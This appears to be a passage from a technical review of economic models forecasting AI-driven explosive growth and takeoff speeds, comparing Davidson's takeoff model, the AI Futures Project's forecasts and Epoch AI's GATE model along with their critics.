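Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts largely to weak links. But weak links slow growth only while they last, and some critics think machines will remove them much sooner than even in the fast scenario.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, makes this case. Bayesian Investor points out that the data behind the automation rates end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that can learn many kinds of task. Past machines each did one job, so the last tasks to be automated took a long time. A robot that could do general physical work as well as a typical person would take over many of those tasks at once. Bayesian Investor expects such robots around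 2030 and growth of at least 30% by 2040. Once no important task depends on human labor, σ between human and machine tasks stops mattering. Growth would still be limited, but by inputs such as energy.

This disagreement is more about the inputs than the model. By the ChatGPT estimates, people still performed 19% of tasks in 2023. For that share to fall below 1% by 2030, it would have to shrink by about a third every year, compared with 1.7% a year in private business and about 4% in the computer industry. At that rate, the model would produce an explosion much earlier than 2060. But the evidence for such a rapid decline is mostly about cognitive work. Bayesian Investor cites the increasing length of the tasks that AI systems can complete and argues that the pattern will extend to physical work. If robots lag by ten or twenty years, the remaining weak links would be physical tasks, and the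 slower calibrations would again be relevant.

Jones and Tonetti have not answered this post, but their work addresses the same point. They describe their two scenarios as extremes and expect reality to be a mixture, which makes the computer scenario an upper bound on speed. They list tasks that they think people will keep doing for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or caring for a confused patient through the night. In the January draft, they also tested a one-time rise of 25% in research productivity, on top of the automation already in the model. With this rise, output after twenty years was 22% above trend instead of 4%. They acknowledge that the 25% figure is arbitrary.

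In the May slides, Jones cites self-driving cars as an example of how long the last steps can take. More than twenty years have passed since DARPA, the American defense research agency, held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles. Jones adds that changes may still be very large in the end, even if they take 30 years instead of 5.

Jones has since modeled faster automation than in either scenario, in work with Korinek and other colleagues. Their extreme scenario, to which they attach no probability, implies that AI takes over roughly 15% of the remaining cognitive tasks each year until 2030. AI's effect on research adds well under 1% to labor productivity by 2030, because physical work still limits the pace of research. So in that model, very fast cognitive automation raises growth sharply without starting the research loop. They regard the research effect as a lower bound, since the model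 leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

### Other simulations on American data

Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024) reach a more skeptical conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*. They worry that if the population stops growing and then falls, the supply of researchers will do the same, and growth in ideas could end. They use three versions of the idea production function to ask whether AI could offset this. AI makes each researcher more productive in one version, increases the effective number of researchers in another, and makes innovation itself easier in the third.

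Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira calibrate their model to US data and find that AI alone may not be enough to keep accelerating the production of ideas. Growth explodes only under very specific combinations of parameters, which they say may be unlikely. They conclude that an explosion is not imminent.

They base "unlikely" on their judgment about the parameters, not on a share of simulation draws. That judgment also concerns AI that supports or multiplies researchers in an economy that otherwise resembles the recent past. Jones and Tonetti instead let machines take over more and more tasks in both production and research, so growth in their model can explode with ordinary returns to research once automation is fast enough.

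### What changes with twelve thousand years of data

A model fitted to a much longer history gives a very different answer. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a study for Open Philanthropy, used estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Its model has one variable, the size of the world economy, whose growth rate may depend on that size. The model does not include tasks, machines or AI.

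Roodman added random shocks to the model because plagues, wars and inventions push output off a smooth path. The effects carry forward, since an economy that shrinks then grows from a lower base. The model is a stochastic differential equation, which specifies how a quantity changes on average and how large the random movements around that average are. Roodman chose the parameters that make the historical record most likely, then used the fitted equation to find the distribution of possible futures.

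In the fitted model, each doubling of world output raises its growth rate by roughly 46%. An explosion is almost certain under the model, and half of the simulated paths reach infinite output by 2047. These results depend on the assumption that a single pattern has governed the economy since before the first cities and will continue to do so. Roodman took the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable over long periods, and did not expect output to become infinite. He also showed that output can collapse when a model includes the depletion of natural resources.

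The model fits recent decades poorly. Ignoring the shocks, an economy that accelerates at this pace reaches infinity after about 1/(0.55 × g) years, where g is its current growth rate. World output was growing by about 3% a year in 2019, so it would reach infinity in about 60 years, around 2080. Reaching infinity by 2047 would require growth of about 6.5%. The model gives the earlier date because its growth rate depends on the size of the economy, and the pattern of earlier millennia implies that an economy as large as that of 2019 should have been growing about twice as fast as it was.

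The choice of period explains much of the contrast with Jones and Tonetti. Over twelve thousand years, growth generally sped up as the economy became larger, so any model that matches that record will contain strong feedback from size to growth. In the United States over the last 70 years, growth in income per person stayed near 2% even as the economy became several times larger. A model that matches this period will therefore contain feedback weak enough to leave growth steady.

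The data also differ in quality. American national accounts since 1950 are detailed, but figures for ancient output are rough guesses that mostly follow population estimates, because historians assume most people lived near subsistence. Growth in the distant past must have been far slower than today's, so it did accelerate over the very long run. The exact shape of that acceleration is uncertain, however, and the date of an explosion depends on it.

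The long acceleration also depended on population growth, so Roodman's date is informative about AI only if AI can restart that feedback loop. A model fitted to the years since 1950 uses data from a period when machines helped researchers but could not replace them, so it provides little evidence about what happens when they can.

Jones and Tonetti face the same choice within their own data when they decide whether the whole private sector or the computer industry is the better guide to AI. Switching from the private sector to the computer industry changes their result from 2.5% growth in 2075 to infinite income before 2060. None of their tests of σ changes the result as much.

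## Takeoff simulations driven by computing power

Jones and Tonetti infer the speed of automation from the history of American industry. AI forecasters instead estimate how much computing power it would take to train an AI that can do a given share of human work, and how soon developers will have that much. Their models use these estimates to calculate the length of a takeoff, which is the time AI takes to get from one level of ability to a much higher one. Davidson (2023) built an early version, the Full Takeoff Model, and described it in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*.

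In this model, takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it could readily automate all of them. The model weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that firms would profit from automating the task and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough chips to run the AI. The model therefore counts tasks that AI could do, even if firms have not yet handed them over.

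### From computing power to automation

The calculation starts with the computing power needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task. Davidson's best guess is 10^36 arithmetic operations with 2020 algorithms, about 300 billion times as many as in the largest training run completed by the time the report appeared in 2023. The estimate builds on Biological Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra that uses comparisons with the human brain. Better algorithms reduce the physical computing power required, so the model tracks effective compute.

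The next input is how much more computing power it takes to train AI that can do all tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess is a factor of 10,000, which puts the 20% mark at 10^32 operations. The evidence is weak and conflicting. OpenAI used about 300 times as much computing power to train its language model GPT-3 as it had for GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that going from 20% of tasks to all of them might take two improvements of that size, or a factor of about 100,000. Brain size suggests a smaller factor. If a 10% larger brain adds about five IQ points, one ten times as large would add about 120, which implies a factor of 100 or less. Davidson considers factors as low as 10 and as high as 100 million plausible.

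Developers cross the gap by spending more, buying better chips and writing better software. These three factors multiply, so their growth rates add. Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" once AI could automate 6% of tasks. After that, world spending on AI chips doubles about every three years, the largest training run triples its share of those chips each year until it reaches a limit, and research spending grows faster. Past data suggest an r of about 5 for chips and 1.25 for software. Davidson and colleagues later used the same value for chips in their threshold formula.

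If people did all the research, effective compute in the largest training run would grow about tenfold every two years, and crossing the gap would take about eight years. A more detailed calculation with additional bottlenecks gives twelve years, which automation reduces to five.

At each small time step, the simulation calculates the effective compute in the largest training run and, from that, the share of tasks AI can do. AI workers then add to the labor available for software research, chip research and ordinary production. Software and chips improve faster and output grows faster, which makes a larger training run possible in the next step. Davidson also assumes that AI can take over software and chip research somewhat more easily than other work, so research speeds up early in the takeoff.

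Tasks that still need people limit the effect. Davidson sets ρ at −0.5, which means σ is about 0.67. Output therefore rises by a factor of 2 to 8 when AI takes over half of the tasks in research, and by a factor of 4 to 64 when it takes over 75%.

Some tasks also require equipment that neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labor on all cognitive tasks would raise world output only about sixfold if equipment stayed fixed. The longer *Takeoff speeds report* puts this limit at about fourfold. Output can grow past the limit only as investment adds equipment or research improves technology.

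### The Monte Carlo simulation

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, programmed the model and ran it 10,000 times. The group's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents the results on a website where visitors can also enter their own values.

For most inputs, Davidson chose a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value. All draws fell between the conservative and aggressive values, with half on each side of the best guess. Within each half, equal proportional ranges were equally likely. For the computing power that full automation requires, Davidson adapted the distribution in Biological Anchors.

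Davidson also correlated some of the inputs, so that runs with fast growth in software spending, for example, tended to have fast growth in chip spending too. Some draws implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, which Davidson considered false in 2023. In these cases, the program kept the training requirement and redrew everything else. Redrawing lowered the median gap from 10,000 to about 2,000.

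| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of takeoff, main simulation | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Years of takeoff, lower training requirements | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Years of takeoff, Davidson's own judgment | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |
| Full automation possible, main simulation | 2029 | 2043 | 2100 or later |
| Full automation possible, lower training requirements | 2027 | 2033 | 2054 |

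The median takeoff is 2.9 years, compared with five years under the best guesses. The smaller gap explains about half of this difference. The rest comes from runs in which AI research is much easier to automate than other work.

The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, on a development version of the website, reports slightly different medians of 3.6 years for takeoff and 2045 for full automation. It defines takeoff the same way, so the difference probably comes from another version of the code or inputs. The published report is the better source for the final results, and the difference is small compared with the spread between runs.

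The takeoff percentiles show how long the transition takes if it happens. They cover only runs in which full automation becomes possible by 2100, which excludes at least 10% of runs. None of the figures above is a probability of explosive growth.

The simulation does produce very fast economic growth, however. Five years before full automation, world output typically doubles every 8.4 years. The doubling time falls to 2.4 years with two years to go, and to 0.7 years with one year to go. Davidson's earlier threshold for explosive growth was 30% a year, which means doubling every 2.6 years, so the typical run passes it about two years before full automation. But Davidson considers these growth rates too high because the model leaves out delays in putting AI to use.

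Davidson adjusted his probabilities for what the model omits. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff of less than a year, because a sudden jump in AI progress could make takeoff very short. He lengthened the other cases by about 30% to account for practical delays. He also expected superintelligence within a year of full automation, and judged a software intelligence explosion, in which software progress keeps accelerating without more chips, more likely than not. He did not calculate that last probability from the simulation draws.

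### Which inputs mattered most

To compare the inputs, Epoch AI moved each one from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The computing power required for full automation had the largest effect on the length of takeoff, and the gap had the second largest. The penalty for having many researchers work in parallel ranked third, followed by the returns to software research, how much easier AI research is to automate than other work, and bottlenecks from human tasks in research. Epoch AI calls this analysis superficial, and changing one input at a time can miss effects that appear only when several change together.

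The two most important inputs are also among the hardest to measure. When Davidson lowered the median training requirement from 10^36 to 10^31 operations, the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years. If full automation requires less computing power, the gap below it can't be as wide. A lower requirement also means the largest training run will still be using a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins, so developers can cross much of the gap by increasing that share.

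The strength of bottlenecks can determine whether growth explodes in the models of Jones and Tonetti and of Davidson and colleagues. It matters less in the takeoff simulations, partly because the takeoff percentiles include only runs that reach full automation. In those runs, human bottlenecks can delay the end of takeoff but not prevent it.

The blog Astral Codex Ten struggled to find settings in the model's online version that removed the explosion in AI progress. A very strong penalty on parallel research removed it, as did the model's preset of conservative values, even with that penalty at its usual level.

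### A hidden assumption about easy tasks

If a forecaster raises Davidson's estimate of the computing power needed for the hardest tasks by a factor of 1,000 but keeps the estimate for the first 20% of tasks, investors in the model start to rapidly increase their spending on AI about two and a half years earlier. This is counterintuitive because the forecaster has learned nothing new about easy tasks.

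Critics traced this to the program's code, which sets the difficulty of every task from two numbers, the total training requirement T and the gap G. AI can do 20% of tasks at T/G operations and 5% of tasks at T/G^1.36. With the best guesses of T = 10^36 and G = 10^4, the 5% mark is at about 10^30.6 operations. With T = 10^39 and G = 10^7, the 20% mark stays at 10^32, but the 5% mark falls to 10^29.5, about a twelfth of what it was. Raising the training requirement for the hardest tasks in this way therefore lowers it for the easiest ones, and AI reaches the 6% wake-up point sooner. Rewriting the code to keep the easy tasks unchanged lengthens takeoff in this example from 8.6 years to 11.

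Davidson replied that if tasks above the 20% mark are close together in difficulty, tasks below it probably are too. That is a reason to expect some connection between the two ranges, but not this particular formula. Davidson also expects going from 1% to 20% automation to take at least about as many tenfold increases in effective compute as going from 20% to 100%, but with the formula in the code it takes less than half as many.

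The critics also questioned Davidson's conclusion that, for a given total requirement, a slower takeoff means earlier full automation. In the model, a wider gap brings full automation forward because weaker AI systems start helping with research sooner. But someone who expects a slow takeoff may also expect stronger bottlenecks. Takeoff is slower and full automation comes later when the gap widens to 10 million, ρ in research falls from −0.5 to −1.25, and AI can no longer make up for less training by thinking longer.

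Automation may also create new tasks that AI cannot yet do, which raises a similar problem. Davidson suggested representing this with stronger bottlenecks and a training requirement that covers the new tasks. The critics replied that this requirement would depend on when AI arrives, which is what the model is supposed to predict.

The Monte Carlo simulation varies the inputs but not the formulas that connect them, so its range of 0.8 to 12.5 years does not reflect the uncertainty these objections are about.

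The dates in Davidson's model are now mostly of historical interest. Davidson expected investors to wake up to AI's potential around 2034, which Astral Codex Ten already thought was much too late. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, notes in *AI Futures Model* (2025) that computing power and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson expected. With newer data, his model's median date for full automation falls in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, Epoch AI's integrated model of AI and the economy, estimates training requirements the same way Davidson's model does.

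### From *AI 2027* to research taste

The AI Futures Project's own forecasts start from AI research instead of the wider economy. In the scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (April 2025) describe AI that automates all coding and then becomes superintelligent within a year. They chose 2027 because they thought it was the most likely year, although their median dates were later.

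The takeoff forecast behind the scenario lists milestones between a superhuman coder and superintelligence. For each step, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need on their own and how much AI would speed them up. For example, a step that would take people eight years would take about five months if AI made research 20 times as fast. With median inputs, each doubling of research speed took about 70% as long as the one before, even with no additional chips. That figure depended on a rough value for the returns to research, which the forecasters derived from their estimate of how long people would need for the first step.

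Some critics saw the model as a formal statement of its builders' beliefs that gives people no new reason to expect an explosion if they did not already expect one. The builders replied that a substantial share of their simulations contain no software-driven explosion.

In December 2025, the group introduced a new model, also called the AI Futures Model. It includes growth in the supply of chips and limits on the computing power available for experiments, and it gives a central role to research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. AI can write code much faster than a company's chips can run experiments, so once coding is fully automated, speeding it up further adds little. Better taste still helps because it produces more progress per experiment.

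In the model, research effort is taste multiplied by the number of experiments. Effort improves software efficiency S through an idea production function with λ = 1, so the growth rate of S is proportional to effort divided by S^β. Suppose taste doubles m times each time effective compute doubles. If the number of chips and experiments is fixed, taste is proportional to S^m and the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(m−β), so progress accelerates if m is above β. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity, meaning a software intelligence explosion that comes from better taste alone.

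With inputs chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the median case has no such explosion. Each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last, which implies m is about 0.8 times β. But in 38% of draws, each doubling takes less time than the last, and in 17% the doublings shorten at least as fast as in the median case of the *AI 2027* forecast.

The group measures takeoff from when AI can replace a company's entire coding staff to when it reaches superintelligence. Superintelligence here means AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional. Takeoff lasts less than a year in 26% of draws and less than three years in 43%. Since 38% of draws contain a taste-only singularity, at least 12% contain one and still take more than a year. Some draws without one reach superintelligence quickly because the supply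 of chips keeps growing.

Lifland's own probabilities are 30% for a takeoff of less than one year and 60% for less than three years. They are higher than the model's mainly because the model leaves out automation in chip research, chip production and the rest of the economy. These figures aren't directly comparable with Davidson's because they measure takeoff between different start and end points.

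Only some of the inputs come from data, and the group describes the rest as intuitive guesses. To estimate how quickly taste improves, it looked at how fast AI had moved through the human range on other measures. By contrast, Davidson and Houlden, whose Monte Carlo estimates begin with fully automated AI research, rely mainly on trends in software efficiency. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, trusts its model's predictions of takeoff speed less than its predictions of dates. He thinks disputes about how to model takeoff currently matter more than better evidence about the inputs.

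### Revisions in 2026

By April, Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The original model set this date by extrapolating the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the evaluation organization METR. In August, the AI Futures Project added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers.

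In a simple version of the programmer method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that full coding automation would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. That puts full coding automation in the spring of 2028.

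The August update also added to the model the training run that developers need before better algorithms result in a better AI, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. In the other direction, Lifland raised the input for how fast taste improves, from 2.1 to 2.3, in response to a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. Kokotajlo was already using 3. The group's forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technology allows, without government intervention to slow it down.

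In November, METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a 1.7-fold speedup caused by AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

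All of the forecasters now think an AI able to replace human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. These figures are personal judgments rather than shares of simulation draws, and they assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Because they concern arrival dates, they do not replace the earlier estimates of 26% and 30% for a takeoff within a year.

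One of their methods keeps only the simulation runs that match METR's estimate. In those runs, the median date for replacing human AI researchers is February 2027, or later if the runs must also match a smaller speedup in May 2026. This filtering is reasonable if the model's equations are right and only its inputs were wrong. But so few runs fit the new evidence that the equations themselves may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error and reached no firm conclusion.

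In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes a different part of the forecast. The AI Futures Model treats the step from automated AI research to superhuman ability in every field as one more research milestone. Skeptics often argue that this step depends on data from fields outside AI research, and METR's findings provide no evidence on whether it does. Tadepalli also thinks more computing power for experiments probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration, in which case AI labor may have contributed less.

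*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) criticizes the task lengths that the original model extrapolated, comparing forecasts with records of work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, extrapolations of METR's measurements give lengths 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. The *AI 2027* scenario overestimates both by a factor of more than 100. This is a serious problem for forecasts based on task length, but it matters less for the programmer method, which the AI Futures Project now weights most heavily.

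By other measures, progress has been much closer to the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. If METR is right about a 1.7-fold speedup from AI, that speedup would be five months ahead of the scenario.

Faster progress before full automation is only partial evidence about what happens afterwards. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, but as only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating if the stock of chips stayed fixed.

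## Epoch AI's integrated model of AI and the economy

In Davidson's takeoff model, the modeler sets the path of AI spending in advance, with slow growth until investors recognize AI's potential and fast growth afterwards. In March 2025, Epoch AI released the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), in which a planner who foresees what AI will be worth decides each year how much of the world's output to invest in it. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues describe the model in a technical paper, *GATE* (2025), and anyone can run it on a website. Its feedback loop runs through the whole economy. Investment buys computing power, which lets AI take over tasks. This raises output, which pays for more investment.

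### From money to effective compute

The planner can buy chips, pay for research on better chips, or pay for research on better software. Effective compute is C = Q × S, where Q is the number of operations the world's AI chips can perform in a year, and S is the efficiency of software, set to 1 at the start of 2025. Better software raises the effective compute of every existing chip at once, while a better chip design improves only chips made afterwards.

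Both kinds of research follow an idea production function. For software, it reads:

growth rate of S = θ × I^λ × S^(−φ) × (log S_max − log S) / log S_max

I is annual spending on software research, θ sets the scale, and φ takes the place of β, so r = λ/φ. The last factor reduces the yield of research as software approaches its maximum efficiency, which by default is 10,000 times the 2025 level. After a hundredfold improvement, S grows half as fast as it would without the limit.

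Buying chips quickly raises their price, because chip factories take years to build. If the planner's purchases in a year equal a fraction x of the existing stock, the average price with default settings is

[(1 + 2x)^4 − 1] / 8x

times the normal one. Adding a quarter of the existing stock costs about twice the normal price per chip, and adding as many chips as already exist costs ten times the normal price. Chips also lose 30% of their capacity each year through failure and obsolescence.

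### From effective compute to automated tasks

The planner divides effective compute between training AI and running it. Training determines which tasks AI can do. At the start, AI can do 10% of all tasks, physical ones included. Above a certain level of training compute, C_start, the share rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, until AI can do everything at a level T:

f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C_train − log C_start) / (log T − log C_start)

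C_train is the effective compute in the largest training run, with an allowance for AI that thinks longer about each problem. By default, this allowance can multiply effective compute by up to 316. C_start is about 10^30.6 operations and T is 10^36.5, and each tenfold increase in C_train between them adds about 15 percentage points to the automation share. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 operations. Even with the full allowance, effective training compute has to grow about 230-fold before AI can take over any new tasks, and about 200-million-fold before it can do all of them.

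The number of AI workers the planner can run depends on the task. Replacing one person takes 10^15 operations a year on the easiest task, a figure based on early programs that recognized printed characters. On the hardest task it takes 10^24, somewhat more than an estimate for the human brain. Under the model's default settings, the computing power available for running AI in 2025 is about 10^28 operations a year, enough for ten trillion workers on the easiest task but only 10,000 on the hardest. If a task requires ten times as much training compute as the largest run so far, AI can still do it by thinking longer, but it then takes 100 times as much computation to run.

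### From automated tasks to output

AI workers and people are interchangeable on tasks that AI can do, and only people can do the rest. The model combines all tasks into effective labor, with σ at 0.61 by default, and output is then

Y = A × (effective labor)^0.65 × (capital)^0.35

A is the general level of technology, and it stays constant. AI therefore raises growth by increasing the number of workers, not by inventing better ways to produce ordinary goods. Erdil and colleagues left such inventions out partly because they would often make output infinite at a finite date, and the planner cannot compare plans that offer infinite consumption. Without them, GATE cannot produce a finite-time singularity. Epoch AI's researchers define explosive growth in GATE as growth in world output of more than 30% a year.

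GATE also rules out a software intelligence explosion. In the model, software research depends on spending, so it can accelerate sharply only if the economy does. Potlogea and Ho (2025) write in *AI and explosive growth redux* that software efficiency could rise by several powers of ten within a year only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, such as 1,000% a year.

The planner tries to make consumption over time as valuable as possible. Consumption counts for 5% less with each year of delay, and each doubling of consumption reduces the value of an extra dollar to 37% of what it was. This discourages investment during a boom. If consumption is growing by 20% a year, a project has to return about 34% a year to be worthwhile. The planner still invests heavily in AI because full automation would let AI do all the work for which people worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year.

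### The defaults and their sources

The table lists the most important defaults, mostly from Epoch AI's current documentation. The automation window is the range of training compute over which the automation share rises. Epoch AI expresses it as a percentage of the distance, in powers of ten, between the largest training run of early 2025 and T.

| Input | Default | Range considered | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
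| Compute to train AI that can do every task (T) | 10^36.5 operations | 10^33 to 10^41 | Cotra's comparisons with the brain and evolution |
| Automation window | 55% | 40% to 80% | Computing trends and guesses about AI's abilities in ten years |
| Tasks AI can do at the start | 10% | 5% to 20% | Share of world output spent on computing |
| Substitution between tasks (ρ) | −0.65 (σ = 0.61) | −5 to −0.2 (σ = 0.17 to 0.83) | Estimates of σ for the whole economy, from 0.45 to 0.87 |
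| Returns to chip research (r) | 5.2 | 4.3 to 7.1 | Davidson's estimate from graphics chips, 2006–2022 |
| Returns to software research (r) | 1.25 | 0.5 to 3 | Studies of several kinds of software |
| Largest possible gain in software efficiency | 10,000-fold | 100-fold to 10^12-fold | Rough arguments from image recognition, the brain and past progress |
| Weight of inputs in fixed supply, such as land | 0 | 0 to 0.3 | Set to zero to leave them out |

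In Epoch AI's experience, T, the automation window and the two returns to research matter most. The evidence for T and the window is thin. T comes from the same report that Davidson used, and Epoch AI itself calls the evidence for the window weak.

The *GATE* paper and the documentation give different returns to research. The documentation gives 5.2 for chips and 1.25 for software, but the exponents in the paper imply only 1.8 and 0.44, so the two software figures are on opposite sides of 1. The figures differ because the paper reduces λ to convert from researchers to dollars but leaves φ unchanged.

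### The default path

With these inputs, the planner immediately puts about 24% of world output into AI, or roughly $25 trillion in 2025, fifty times the $500 billion announced for Stargate, OpenAI's data center project. World growth then reaches 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call this "far too aggressive to be plausible". Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that announced the model, says automation raises growth to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year, and advises readers not to take the results as precise predictions.

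Potlogea and Ho place more emphasis on how little automation the acceleration requires. Growth can exceed 20% when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% when AI can do 50% to 70% of them. They had expected bottlenecks to hold growth back for longer.

The model includes bottlenecks, but automation moves past them quickly on the default path. If AI labor were unlimited on every task AI can do, raising the automation share from 10% to 30% would multiply effective labor by at most 1.9, so output would less than double even after capital caught up. An economy growing by 20% a year would reach that limit within four years. Growth above 20% can therefore continue only if AI keeps taking over new tasks, so the result depends more on the speed of automation than on the 30% share.

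### What delays the acceleration and what prevents it

The same calculation shows how much difference stricter assumptions about labor could make. Each entry in the table is the largest factor by which automation could multiply effective labor, starting from an automation share of 10%.

| Automation share | Default σ, workers change tasks | Default σ, workers cannot change tasks | σ = 0.17, workers change tasks |
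|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 40% | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 70% | 16 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| 90% | 264 | 29 | 14 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Stricter bottlenecks lower every limit except the last. They postpone the gains from automation until AI can do nearly everything, but do not remove them, because GATE normally ends in full automation. Similarly, Potlogea and Ho found in their simulations that making bottlenecks much stricter than the default usually did not prevent a large acceleration within the first five years, though they give no growth rates for particular values of ρ.

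They also tested three other obstacles:

- Externalities in AI development. Companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, so they do too little of it. To imitate this, the planner treats research spending as if it were only a tenth as effective.
- Investor uncertainty. The planner thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks.
- Labor frictions. People whose tasks AI takes over never move to other tasks.

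The first obstacle barely changes the model's AI investment in 2025. Adding the second lowers it from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above the actual level. With all three, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak in the 20th century. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

The uncertainty test is milder than it seems because it changes what the planner believes but not what AI can do. In the simulation, AI always reaches the highest automation share that the planner considers possible, so the pessimistic half of the planner's beliefs is always wrong. Once AI passes 30% automation, the planner knows this and invests accordingly. The 12% growth rate occurs later, at 40% automation.

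If the pessimistic belief were true and automation stopped at 30%, effective labor could not even double, and growth would fall back after a brief rise. A low ceiling on automation is therefore the one change discussed here that clearly prevents explosive growth in GATE. With a ceiling of 80%, effective labor could still grow about 45-fold before the tasks left to humans held it back. Epoch AI reports that if the ceiling is high enough, the path up to it usually looks similar to the default one.

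Changes to the computing inputs also mostly delay the jump in growth. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin tried several on the model's website for their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025). Narrowing the automation window from 55% to 40% means AI needs about 40 times as much training compute before it takes over any new tasks, but this moved the jump only from 2027 to 2028. With the most pessimistic settings the website allowed, world growth still reached 10% in 2030. Benzell objected that a model like this should allow for the possibility of no takeoff.

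Epoch AI says that GATE probably predicts poorly close to full automation and afterwards. For example, the planner stops training AI once AI can do every human task, although AI that could do things no person can might be very valuable. Explosive growth with all three obstacles in place occurs at this stage. The 12% figure comes from an earlier stage, where the model should be more reliable.

### Why these results do not add up to a probability

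None of the GATE exercises described here draws the parameters jointly from probability distributions. The technical paper, the documentation and Potlogea and Ho's essay all report single runs or comparisons between a few chosen settings, and Epoch AI describes even a systematic sensitivity analysis as future work. There is therefore no figure for the share of random draws in which GATE produces a given outcome. *Monte Carlo analysis* does report such a share for Davidson's takeoff model, in which 89% of runs reach full automation before 2100.

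The website has ready-made scenarios that set the parameters to their 5th percentile, median or 95th percentile values, but these do not give the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results. If four inputs were independent, all four would exceed their 95th percentiles in only about six of every million draws, so a scenario that sets them all that high would be much more extreme than a 95th percentile result. It would be less extreme if high values tend to occur together, but working out by how much would require estimating the correlations.

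Trying many settings does not solve the problem. Potlogea and Ho say that their simulations produce a significant acceleration more often than not, but that frequency depends on the settings they chose to run. Someone who changed one input at a time from the defaults would find fast growth in most runs, because many of them would resemble the default path. All of these runs also share the model's structure. If there is a 50% chance that AI can never do more than 30% of tasks, a model without that limit will produce fast growth far too often, however many settings one tries.

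Potlogea and Ho's conclusion is more modest than their simulations. They think it is a mistake to give growth above 30% this century a chance of less than 1% or more than 99%. This is a judgment about the whole debate, with GATE as one piece of evidence.

### Criticism from both sides

Benzell and Fradkin both put the chance of world growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and studying the model hardly changed their estimates. Both accept that AI could soon become very powerful, but they argue that output could not grow so quickly. There would be no time to build robots for physical work by 2027, so AI would have to take over practically all remote work, which Benzell roughly estimates at a quarter of employment. Epoch AI acknowledges that GATE lets AI replace people on every task without robots, and that in practice AI would often need extra equipment.

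Another objection is that GATE applies one value of σ to every pair of tasks, so bus driving substitutes for hedge trimming as well as it does for airplane repair. Benzell thinks that most pairs of tasks may substitute for each other fairly well, but that the few that cannot will hold back the economy, and therefore recommends setting σ lower than an average across tasks would suggest. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, adds that σ is unlikely to stay constant. AI that now helps experienced staff with routine work could later manage or replace them. Golub thinks many of GATE's qualitative predictions might not hold if σ changes over time or differs between parts of the economy. Golub also asks for more discussion of new tasks for people, which GATE does not include.

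Both reviews question the planner. Real AI companies compete, and Benzell expects them to duplicate much of each other's training. If five leading companies each trained their own model, the largest run would have a fifth of the computing power. With GATE's defaults, that lowers the automation share by about 10 percentage points, a modest delay. The savings decision may matter more. Full automation would shift income from workers to the owners of capital, so growth would depend on how much those owners save. A model with a single average household cannot represent this shift. Benzell would let users choose the savings rate.

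Golub points out that competition can also push investment above the planner's level, if companies overspend to win a market that only one can dominate. Companies ignore the dangers of AI research as well as its wider benefits, so it is unclear whether society does too little of it. The test in which research appears only a tenth as effective therefore covers just one of several ways real investment could differ from the planner's.

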